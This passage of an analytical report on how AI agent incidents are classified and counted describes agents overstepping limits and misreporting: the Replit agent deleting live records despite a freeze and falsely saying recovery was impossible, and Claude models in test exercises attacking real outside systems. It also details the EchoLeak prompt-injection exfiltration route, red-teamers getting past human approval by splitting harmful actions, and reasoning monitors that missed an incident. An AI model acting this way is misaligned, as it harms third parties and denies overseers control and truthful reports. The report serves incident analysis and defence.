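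Descriptions of EchoLeak emphasize different parts of the flaw. In its official description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft calls it "AI command injection", after the way the attack begins. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", after the boundary between outside text and internal data that the model crosses. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, describes a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His description comes closest to a compound failure, because the leak needs all three conditions.

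According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers, but it could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and retrieved files. The harm category is therefore potential loss of confidential or personal data. Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability, not a realised harm, although the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it a "real-world" exploit. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be a hazard.

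The three ASI codes that OWASP's tracker gives EchoLeak all fit this evidence, and each suggests a different repair.

| Label kept | Evidence that it fits | Safeguard it suggests | Contributing causes it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An outsider's instructions changed what Copilot put in its answer | A better filter for injected instructions | The mixing of outside email with internal files; the gaps in the output controls |
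| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Copilot used its permitted search and display functions in a way that exposed data | Strict limits on links and images in answers | The instructions that the filter missed; the default setting |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The email stayed in the mailbox until a later question brought it into the context | Separation of outside email from internal material | The gaps in the output controls |
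| Potential loss of confidential data | Anything in Copilot's context could have reached the outsider | Tighter access to sensitive files | The whole route by which the data would have left |

ASI03 arguably applies, because the outsider in effect used the employee's access. ASI09 does not apply, because the employee did not act on the answer.

An analyst limited to one code would probably choose ASI01 (goal hijack), since everything else followed from the injected instructions. But Microsoft already had a filter for such instructions, and it failed. A manager who saw only the "goal hijack" label might spend the whole budget on improving that filter.

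Reddy and Gujral compare eight safeguards with six parts of the attack. They expect a strict separation between trusted and untrusted text to help against the injected instructions, but not to block the outgoing request. They expect the request to be blocked if the employee's program can contact only a strictly limited set of addresses, but this limit does nothing about the instructions. They ran no experiments, so their comparison is better evidence of which part of the attack each safeguard addresses than of how well any of them works. The changes they attribute to Microsoft also address more than one part. One restricts Copilot's use of outside messages, and another strips some links and images from incoming content.

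### A database deletion without an attacker

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin described what the app should do in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. SaaStr later published its own account, which makes it possible to reconstruct the failure in six steps:

1. Replit's platform used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it (tools and permissions).
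2. SaaStr put live business records into the app without realising that the test version shared their database (organisation).
3. Lemkin ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's platform had no means of enforcing a freeze (human oversight).
4. The agent received empty results from the database and ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles (model).
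5. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. It had no access to Replit's documentation on backups (model; context and memory).
6. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, although, as The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a way to restore the database (human oversight).

Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The shared database and the false claim about recovery contributed to different parts of the harm. The shared database made the deletion possible, while the false claim could only have made the loss longer or larger.

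The public accounts do not fully explain the agent's behaviour. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent admitted to "panicking" when it saw the empty results. The model generated that explanation after Lemkin questioned it, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the commands. SaaStr says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Nolan leaves open whether the agent invented the claim about recovery or did not know that recovery was possible. The missing documentation makes the second explanation plausible but does not rule out the first.

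This uncertainty affects the label because OWASP's description of ASI10 includes agents that conceal what they do. Even without deception, the evidence supports two codes.

| Label kept | Evidence that it fits | Safeguard it suggests | Contributing causes it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent ran destructive commands that its permissions allowed | Approval for deletions; separate test and live databases | The agent's disregard of the freeze; the false claim about recovery |
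| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent deleted data after repeated instructions to change nothing | Better training; monitoring for unusual behaviour | The shared database; the lack of an enforceable freeze; the missing documentation |
| Economic or property harm | SaaStr temporarily lost business records | Backups that work without the agent's help | Every cause of the deletion |
| Reputational harm | The deletion drew public criticism of Replit | Quick disclosure and compensation | Every cause of the deletion |

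ASI02 and ASI10 both fit this failure because Replit's software permitted the deletion but Lemkin had forbidden it. Their rules seem to contradict each other, since ASI02 applies only when an agent stays within its granted privileges and ASI10 covers harmful behaviour outside its authorised scope. Neither code alone records the mismatch between what the software permitted and what Lemkin had authorised, which is the most useful fact about the failure. ASI09 fits less well. Lemkin may have trusted the agent's claim about recovery, but the agent, not a person, took the action that caused the loss.

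The ASI10 label in OWASP's launch post draws attention to the agent's behaviour, but Replit's main repair was the automatic separation of test and live databases, announced by its chief executive, Amjad Masad. According to SaaStr, this would have prevented the deletion, which is plausible because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it. A perfectly obedient model would also have prevented it, but Replit could separate the databases within days.

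ASI10 still matters after the separation, because an agent that ignores a freeze can damage code or test data. Replit also announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a real freeze. Better access to documentation addressed the false claim about recovery. Replit therefore needed several repairs for what many lists record as one failure.

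The harm categories come from the OECD monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). According to its AI-generated explanation, the event led to "permanent data loss", but SaaStr and Nolan both reported that Lemkin recovered the data. The label "economic/property" is correct either way, but the entry would mislead a reader who used it to judge severity.

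### Claude models in real outside systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents that happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

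- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
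- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic examined the Mythos 5 run most closely. The sequence below combines that examination with details about the preparations from an earlier Anthropic account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Point in the run | What happened | Layer |
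|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise, misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed the open connection | Organisation; tools and permissions |
| Before the start | The prompt ruled out internet access but did not say which systems the model could attack | Context and memory |
| Before the start | Anthropic left out the misuse safeguards of its public models, as is standard in such tests, and real-time monitoring was lacking | Human oversight |
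| Action 30 | The model reached the real internet with credentials that it had found in the exercise | Tools and permissions |
| Actions 60–82 | The model chose to publish a malicious package, noticed signs that the public registry was real, and then concluded that it was simulated | Model |
| Actions 85–560 | The model looked for an email account, a phone number and money so that it could register | Model |
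| Actions 1,395–1,450 | The model published the package, and outside systems began to install it | Model; tools and permissions |
| Actions 1,456–1,560 | The model used credentials from one of these systems to enter a security company's database | Model; tools and permissions |
| Action 1,881 | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package | Human oversight |

Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it, about an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package. That weakness also contributed to the harm, but it falls outside the six layers, which cover only the agent and the people around it.

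### Three readings of the Claude incidents

Anthropic changed its description of these events within six weeks. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. In September it withdrew that reading and attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. News coverage tended to describe the events as a security breach. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, reported that the models had reached the internet "to hack third-party organizations".

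Each reading answers a different question, and lists that ask only one of these questions will record different failures.

| What the list asks | Entry for the case | Safeguard it suggests | Contributing causes it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weakness in the system made the event possible? | Configuration error: an open internet connection | Isolation of the test environment | The model's treatment of the evidence; the prompt's silence about scope |
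| What did the intruder do? | Security breach: a malicious package, stolen credentials and entry to a database | Better protection at the outside companies | The test conditions; the reasons for the model's actions |
| What did the AI system get wrong? | Misjudgement: biased reasoning and recklessness | Training, behavioural tests and monitoring | The open connection; the missing safeguards; the prompt's silence about scope |

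MITRE ATLAS suits the breach reading because it catalogues attackers' methods. Ezell and colleagues' scheme could support either of the other two readings, because a misconfigured connection belongs among its system or contextual factors and biased reasoning resembles what it calls a cognitive error.

The evidence for a configuration error is strong. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection was therefore a necessary condition, but this does not make it the only cause.

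Several experiments support the misjudgement reading. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then showed each tool result, without the rest of the run, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. The model could therefore recognise such evidence, but interpreted it differently in the context of the run.

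Anthropic also restarted the run from a point just before the model committed to its plan. When researchers added clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from 11 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with its plan stayed near 45 per cent. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of continuations.

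In another experiment, researchers tested the effect of the prompt's silence about scope by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of continuations when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. Clear instructions therefore mattered, and so did the model's tendency to continue what it had already begun. The continuations started partway through a harmful run, so these percentages may not apply to a fresh run.

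Comparing models gives further evidence that the model layer contributed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three models ran in the same environment, so a configuration error cannot explain the difference. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real internet, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated.

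A related incident makes it harder to explain the failures by configuration alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Isolation would have prevented the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment, but it does not help when a model needs the internet for its work.

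### Codes and safeguards for the Claude incidents

The registry's evidence rules support several ASI codes for the Mythos 5 run. Some of them fit awkwardly because OWASP designed the list mainly for people who defend agents, and here the agent carried out the attack.

| Label kept | Evidence that it fits | Safeguard it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The model used another company's leaked credentials | Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions |
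| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The model placed a hostile package in a public registry | Screening of new packages |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Hidden code in the package reached credentials on an outside system | Stronger isolation of code under inspection |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The model harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise | Training and monitoring of the model |

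None of the four codes records that the internet connection was open or that the prompt did not mention scope. ASI05 comes closest to covering the connection because its rule includes escapes from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain a program. But the models did not have to escape, since the connection was already open. ASI01 does not fit because no attacker redirected the models.

The harms that occurred fall under unauthorised access to organisations' data and, in the Opus 4.7 incident, loss of records. Ranking the incidents by harm puts a different one at the top than ranking them by the model's conduct. Anthropic's July account describes the Opus 4.7 attack as having the most serious impact, because the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 is the main concern in the September assessment, because of how it dealt with evidence that its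 surroundings were real.

The broad label "misjudgement" also hides differences between the models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly explained away the signs that its target was real. Stating more clearly what is authorised might therefore help more with a model that behaves like Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 also needed to handle evidence better.

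Even a label that correctly identifies a cause can lead to a weak safeguard. If the problem is biased reasoning, an obvious response is to monitor what the model writes as it reasons. Anthropic tested such monitors on the three main incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. But the filters Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. These safeguards could have stopped the attacks without correcting the reasoning behind them.

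This account depends heavily on Anthropic's own analysis. The company found no single root cause in the model's training and has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate the incidents. METR's findings could change which causes appear most important.

### How typical such combinations are

All three failures required several conditions at once, but they are not a representative sample. Each attracted unusual attention, and detailed investigations tend to find more causes than short ones. Two broader sources help show whether such combinations are common.

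In the year of tests behind Microsoft's revised taxonomy, testers most consistently got past human approval. They wore reviewers down with requests, exploited agents that asked for approval unpredictably, and split harmful actions into small steps, none of which clearly needed review even though the combined result did.

Microsoft describes prompt injection and memory poisoning as "frequently combined". The combination works well because an instruction in outside content needs to reach the agent's memory only once. The agent can then carry it into later sessions, where a filter that checks only new content may miss it.

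In many of the highest-impact attacks, testers first got an agent to disclose how it worked, often just by asking. They then used details about its tools or approval rules to plan the next steps. Several tests produced complete attacks, from outside content to serious results such as stolen data, without any human action after the agent had started. EchoLeak has a similar structure, since an employee's ordinary question was enough to trigger it.

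These findings make it likely that attacks on agents often combine weaknesses, but Microsoft gives neither the number of tests nor the share in which two failure modes occurred together. Its phrase "frequently combined" could mean a third of the tests or nearly all of them. Testers also look for combinations that work, so their results may contain more compound failures than everyday use does.

Adversarial tests also reveal little about cases like Replit's. Kumar and colleagues found that 92 of the 487 records in their registry had no adversary, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. The registry covers only publicly disclosed events, so these figures are not failure rates, but they show that failures without an attacker are too common in the public record to neglect. Many records also carry more than one ASI code, but overlapping definitions can give an incident two codes even if it had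 only one cause.

None of the three traced cases involved a fault in the links between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concentrates on failures of this kind, which arise when two or more agents interact, and groups them by who can govern the agents.

| Setting | Who can change the agents or their rules | Difficulty |
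|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The organisation must govern the combined system as well as each agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment and agree on rules | No organisation can impose a repair on all the others, and their incentives may conflict |
| Open environments | Agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority | Failures can spread through large populations of agents |

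Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions "that no single organisation's controls can reach". Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent orders too much stock because a supplier's agent sent it a false sales forecast. The retailer might label the failure inadequate checking, and the supplier might label it a data error. Both labels could be accurate, but neither would show that the two companies needed a shared rule for confirming forecasts. If both companies reported it separately, a database could count it as two unrelated failures.

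The Claude incidents raised a similar problem of responsibility, although Anthropic found that each involved a single model instance, with no coordination between agents. Anthropic controlled the model and the prompt, Irregular built the exercise, and an outside security company ran the scanner that leaked its credentials. None of them could have made all the relevant repairs alone. Splitting control between organisations can therefore complicate a failure even when only one agent is involved.

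Reid and colleagues describe their material as a selection weighted by current evidence "rather than a complete catalogue", and they exclude failures of single agents, so their selection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Neither it nor Microsoft's tests can show what share of all agent failures have two or more contributing causes, or what share have causes in different layers. Estimating these shares would require a defined set of incidents investigated in similar depth. Otherwise, an incident with one recorded cause may have had only one, or it may have had others that nobody looked closely enough to find.

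## How one label per incident changes the counts

Even when investigators find every contributing cause of a failure, a chart with one category per incident can show only one of them. If a database keeps all the labels as well as a primary label, anyone can calculate how much the chart omits and which categories it affects most.

### Any-label and primary-label counts

Take a set of *N* incidents, each with at least one label. Three quantities describe what happens to a category *i*:

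- The any-label count, *A*ᵢ, is the number of incidents that carry label *i*, alone or with others.
- The primary-label count, *P*ᵢ, is the number of incidents that have *i* as their primary label.
- The share suppressed is *S*ᵢ = 1 − *P*ᵢ/*A*ᵢ.

The share suppressed lies between 0 and 1 because an incident's primary label is always one of its labels. A share of 0.9 means that the category's bar on the chart leaves out nine in ten of the incidents that carry its label, and a share of 0 means that it leaves out none. In a single-label record, the one label serves as the primary label, and the any-label count can't be calculated.

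If a collection of *N* incidents carries *T* labels in total, keeping one label per incident drops *T* − *N* of them, so the share lost is 1 − *N*/*T*. This share depends only on the average number of labels per incident. If the average is two, half of the labels are lost. The rule for choosing the primary label affects which categories lose labels, but not how many are lost in total.

### Ten incidents with one weakness in common

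Suppose a company has had ten incidents with its agents, and in all ten the agent had more access than it needed. Four also involved prompt injection, three a compromised outside component, and two a poisoned memory. The tenth involved none of these. The company's form asks staff to file each incident under its earliest cause, which they take to mean the first event. Excessive permissions are a standing condition, not an event, so staff choose that category only when nothing else fits.

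| Category | Any-label count | Primary-label count | Share suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Supply-chain compromise | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 47% |

Excessive permissions rank last when only primary labels are counted and first when every applicable label is counted. A manager who saw only the primary labels would probably start with a filter for injected instructions, which could have helped in at most four of the ten incidents. Tighter permissions were relevant to all ten, although they might not have prevented all of them, since an agent can also do damage with access it needs.

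Nine of the 19 labels are lost, all from the same category. But "earliest cause" can reasonably be read another way. The permissions existed before any of the attacks, so a clerk could file all ten incidents under excessive permissions and leave the other three categories empty. Nine labels would still be lost, but from different categories. Two departments could therefore follow the same written rule and report opposite priorities.

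Primary labels can also create false trends. Suppose the company has ten more incidents in the next quarter, again all with excessive permissions, but only five also involve another problem. Under the company's usual reading of the rule, the primary-label count for permissions rises from one to five, even though the any-label count stays at ten.

Any-label counts are also awkward because the bars add up to 19 for ten incidents. Some people object that this is double counting, but it is harmless as long as readers take each bar as a share of the ten incidents, not of the 19 labels.

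Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, assigned one category to each of 6,639 records, most of them software vulnerabilities. A political deepfake fits three of their categories, and they warn that such overlap inflates the count for whichever category the classifier tends to choose. This problem is separate from ordinary classifier error.

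### Why combinations disappear

A co-occurrence count is the number of incidents that carry two particular labels together. Let *x*ᵣᵢ be 1 if incident *r* carries label *i*, and 0 if it does not. The co-occurrence count for two different categories *i* and *j* is then

*C*ᵢⱼ = Σᵣ *x*ᵣᵢ*x*ᵣⱼ

In a single-label record, exactly one of the *x* values is 1, so the product of the values for any two different categories is 0. Every co-occurrence count in a single-label database is therefore zero, whatever happened in the incidents.

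In the ten-incident example, excessive permissions occur with prompt injection four times, with a supply-chain compromise three times and with memory poisoning twice. If each incident gets only one label, all three counts become zero. An analyst who didn't know how the form worked might conclude that prompt injection does damage without excessive permissions.

The launch post for OWASP's agentic list has the same property, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues give each example one code.

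### Pairs of risks in 100 software advisories

Real co-occurrence counts are available for software flaws. GitHub publishes security advisories, public notices of vulnerabilities in open-source software. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that referred to language-model components. They drew a random sample of 100 from those that affected relevant packages. Two annotators independently labelled each advisory with every category that applied from OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, then settled their differences by discussion. Their initial agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

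In the final labels, 63 advisories had one label and 37 had several.

| Category | Advisories with this label | Most frequent partner | Advisories shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Excessive agency | 12 |
| Excessive agency | 20 | Supply chain | 12 |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Improper output handling; excessive agency | 10 with each |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | Supply chain | 8 |
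| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Sensitive information disclosure; data and model poisoning | 2 with each |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Prompt injection | 10 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Supply chain; unbounded consumption | 2 with each |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None | 0 |

The 37 advisories contain 74 co-occurrences, counting every pair of categories assigned to the same advisory. An advisory with three labels contributes three pairs. If each advisory had only one label, the total would be zero.

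Seven advisories combine prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In the example from Shifat and colleagues, an attacker's prompt influences what the model passes to a tool, the software fails to check it, and a component that can run commands executes it. A developer could break this chain in at least two places without making the model better at resisting malicious prompts.

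Based on the published counts, if a single-label rule always gave prompt injection precedence because it came first, improper output handling would lose at least 10 of its 12 advisories, or at least 83 per cent.

A different rule changes the ranking. Suppose an analyst files each advisory by where the faulty component came from, so that "supply chain" takes precedence over "excessive agency" wherever both apply. Excessive agency would drop from 20 advisories to at most eight. Unbounded consumption would keep at least 13 of its 17 advisories under any rule, because it shares no more than four with other categories. Excessive agency, which ranks above unbounded consumption when every applicable label is counted, would then rank well below it.

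These 100 advisories are a small sample, and they describe disclosed flaws rather than incidents that harmed someone. Still, they show that the reversal in the ten-incident example can occur in real data.

GitHub's own records have a more basic gap, which keeping every label would not fix. An advisory about the library spacy-llm correctly carries the CWE label for code injection, but the record has no field for the attacker's route through a prompt template. The standard fields do not even indicate whether a flaw involves a language model, so Shifat and colleagues had to review 133 packages by hand.

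### How Kumar and colleagues built the registry

The most useful data on agents come from the Agent Incident Registry, whose evidence rules for the ASI codes helped to classify the three traced cases. The version that Kumar and colleagues analysed has 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026.

According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the project's public website, the team gathers leads by type of source and never by type of attack. The sources include incident databases, vulnerability feeds, press reports, researchers' write-ups and court filings. This is a sensible precaution when counting categories, because a search for "prompt injection" would mostly find incidents of that type. Each record needs at least one source that the team has retrieved and a verbatim quotation from it. The quotation proves that someone made the claim, but not that every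 detail is true. Thirty records rely on secondary reporting.

One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then checked all 487 records. This is a good way to catch omissions, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels. Shifat and colleagues tested for that agreement on their advisories, but Kumar and colleagues did not do so on the registry.

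Many of the 487 records are demonstrations in which nobody was harmed. Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative AI system, one that produces text or other content, took the action itself. The totals below add up their figures by how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 56 | 44 |
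| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Overall, 24 per cent of the records involve realised harm, but the share is 83 per cent in the first two rows combined and about 1 per cent in the last two. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 72 per cent of the records, so a count of attack methods in the registry depends heavily on what security researchers chose to test.

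### Half of the codes in the registry

Kumar and colleagues judged 451 of the 487 records to be within the scope of OWASP's agentic list. The other 36 mostly concern perception or planning errors in systems that do not use generative AI. The 451 records have 964 ASI codes in total, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of the records (78 per cent) have more than one.

Keeping one code per record would preserve 451 codes and discard 513, or 53 per cent.

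| Quantity | With every code | With one code per record |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in total | 964 | 451 |
| Records with two or more codes | 350 | 0 |
| Pairs of codes in the same record | At least 676 | 0 |

The minimum of 676 pairs follows from the published totals. The 101 records with a single code account for 101 of the 964 codes, which leaves 863 for the other 350 records. The number of pairs is smallest when those codes are spread as evenly as possible, with two codes in 187 records and three in 163. A record with two codes contains one pair and a record with three contains three, so the minimum is 187 + 489 = 676. If some records have four or five codes, the true number is higher.

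The 53 per cent loss is an average across the ten codes, weighted by how often each occurs, and some codes probably lose more than others. A rule that labels each incident by its earliest cause would probably suppress ASI08 (cascading failures) and ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation) most, since both describe what happens after something else has gone wrong.

The registry stores the code that its makers consider dominant in a separate field, so anyone with the data can calculate the share suppressed for each code. But the choice of dominant code is not always obvious. The team uses automatic rules to rank the codes and keeps an audit file of cases where the curator disagreed with the rules about which code should come first.

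### How far to trust the average of 2.14

The 53 per cent figure depends on the accuracy of the codes used to calculate it. Software rules alone coded 175 of the 451 records. Another 271 kept at least one code that a curator had assigned earlier, and someone coded the other five by hand as explicit exceptions.

The rules derive codes mainly from other fields in the record, which can exaggerate how often two codes occur together. For example, if one rule assigned ASI04 (supply chain) to every record that involves an MCP server, and another assigned ASI02 (tool misuse) to every record in which such a server ran a harmful command, every record coded by the second rule would get both codes. Their co-occurrence would then partly reflect the rules. Only 175 records were coded by rules alone, so at least 175 of the 350 records with several codes have some human input. Even in those, a curator may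 have chosen one code and a rule may have added the rest.

If half of the 513 additional codes were wrong, about 707 codes would remain, and keeping one per record would still discard about 36 per cent of them, a smaller but not negligible loss.

The registry also seems to have too few codes. For all 487 records, it is unknown what the agent's tools could reach, and for 390 of them, the sources do not reveal whether a safeguard worked. Journalists and researchers tend to describe how an attack began and what it achieved, but they often leave out permissions. ASI03 covers the abuse of privileges, but nobody can assign it unless a source mentions those privileges. An analyst would therefore struggle to use the registry to find a weakness shared by many different attacks, like the one in the ten-incident example.

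The registry's makers also work for a company that sells agent-security products, which Kumar and colleagues declare as a conflict of interest relevant to both collection and coding. The security company Enkrypt AI runs the registry's website, and the software company Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had acquired Enkrypt AI. A company that sells security products might be inclined to see several risks where a neutral coder would see one. Nothing suggests that this happened, but having a second coder independently label even 50 records would be a useful check.

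### Counts of records and rates of failure

Kumar and colleagues rule out using their code counts to estimate how common each kind of failure is or to rank risks. The registry is a sample of public disclosures rather than of agent behaviour. It doesn't record how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed, so the counts can't be converted into failure rates. One research site supplied the largest block of records, and companies with well-organised disclosure programmes appear more often because they publish more. A malware campaign with thousands of victims and a single failed test each get one record.

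The public website is less consistent. It warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", but also invites researchers to use the registry for claims such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". Enkrypt AI calls such a claim a query rather than an opinion.

Whether goal hijack accounts for most records can depend on how they are counted. If 60 of 100 records carried its code, ASI01, but only 35 had it as their dominant code, goal hijack would account for most records by any-label count but not by primary-label count. Neither result would apply to agent incidents in general, because the records are not a representative sample. The claim could at best describe the registry, and the author would still need to state which count it uses.

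The 53 per cent figure describes what a one-code rule would do to these 451 records, not how often agents fail, so it does not depend on a representative sample in the same way. Another database might lose a different share.

Searches also miss events that belong in a collection. Wang and colleagues gathered 695 failures in human-agent interaction from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over. They should have included 23 of these. If that rate holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 failures, a third as many as it found. All 23 fitted the team's existing categories, so the categories were probably adequate even though the counts were too low.

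### Failures without an attacker

Counts by ASI code also don't show whether anyone attacked the agent. ASI02 (tool misuse) can apply whether or not an outsider was involved, and the registry's rule for ASI10 (rogue agents) covers both an agent that exceeds its authority and one that an adversary operates.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent had to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the requirement for two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The registry's rule for ASI03 would fit, because the agent misused inherited privileges. The theft from the trading agent AIXBT, in which an attacker broke into a control dashboard, also falls under ASI03. A chart would show two cases of the same kind, even though Amazon needed an approval step that an agent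 couldn't bypass and AIXBT's operators needed to keep an outsider from getting into the dashboard.

The registry separately records when a failure involved no attacker, so Kumar and colleagues could identify 92 such failures among all 487 records. Their mechanisms include destructive commands, posts the agent published without being asked, and errors in controlling physical machines.

The headline figure understates the last group. Of the 92 failures, the agent itself acted in 82, and 77 of those caused harm. Only 38 of the 82 involved generative AI, and 34 of those caused harm. The other 44 cases include 43 with harm, and both numbers exactly match the registry's totals for physical systems without generative AI. Enkrypt AI counts systems that drive among its agents. Nearly half of the 92 failures therefore probably concern machines such as self-driving cars, and 38 is a better figure for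 agents built around language models.

Even 38 is far more than in the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues chose for comparison, which has no tests without an attacker. That benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the material that their tools return. In one test, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books it.

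The benchmark pairs each of 17 ordinary requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 tests. All of them are prompt injection, so one label is enough to describe how each test begins. The total reflects the number of combinations, so one more ordinary request would add 62 tests without adding a new kind of failure.

In some of the tests, an agent has to take two steps to steal data, first retrieving it and then sending it to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 completed the first step in about 33 per cent of valid tests, and then sent the data in about 98 per cent of those. A limit on where the agent could send email might have stopped many of these thefts even after the model had obeyed the attacker, but the label "prompt injection" doesn't record that the limit was missing.

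Kumar and colleagues matched the benchmark's 17 requests to three of the twelve kinds of system in their registry: assistants for office work (434 tests), agents that use a web browser (434 tests) and coding agents (186 tests). This match is fairly generous, since the tests run in a general-purpose framework and only resemble those three settings.

An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a live database, as Replit's did, because the tests measure resistance to instructions hidden by attackers, and Replit's agent faced none. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and its means of recovery. To test for a failure like Replit's, a tester could give an agent access to live data, tell it to change nothing, return an empty result from the database and see what it does.

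InjecAgent is a single benchmark from 2024, designed to test only prompt injection. Wang and colleagues reviewed a wider range, including benchmarks for tool misuse and for an agent's ability to recognise risks. They found that these benchmarks fix the user's role and test whether the model behaves safely. The benchmarks do not vary what the user knows, when the user can stop the agent or whether anyone can undo the result, although all three affected the outcome in the Replit case. This supports the conclusion that tests neglect failures without an attacker, but the two teams' evidence is not fully independent, since the registry also draws on incident databases.

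A developer can't tell from either count, 92 failures or 38, how many tests of this kind it needs. Kumar and colleagues caution against setting test priorities by the number of records. A company whose agent can delete customer data has reason to test for accidental deletion even if the registry contains only one such case.

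## How overlapping categories make labels unreliable

Counting every label helps only if the labels are right, and they are hardest to get right where categories overlap. Lambros and Wilson, who belong to the OWASP working group behind the Top 10 for language-model applications, measured how often labeling goes wrong. To test whether the experts' ranking of risks matched public records of failures, they gave each record a single category, then checked a sample by hand. Their paper is an exploratory analysis, not an official OWASP document.

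### How each record got its category

The collection began with 7,714 records from four public databases. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Three vulnerability databases (CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV) supplied 6,297 of those, and AIAAIC supplied the other 342. About 95 per cent of the sortable records therefore come from databases of software flaws, and many of those flaws may never have harmed anyone, although OWASP describes the research behind its list as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

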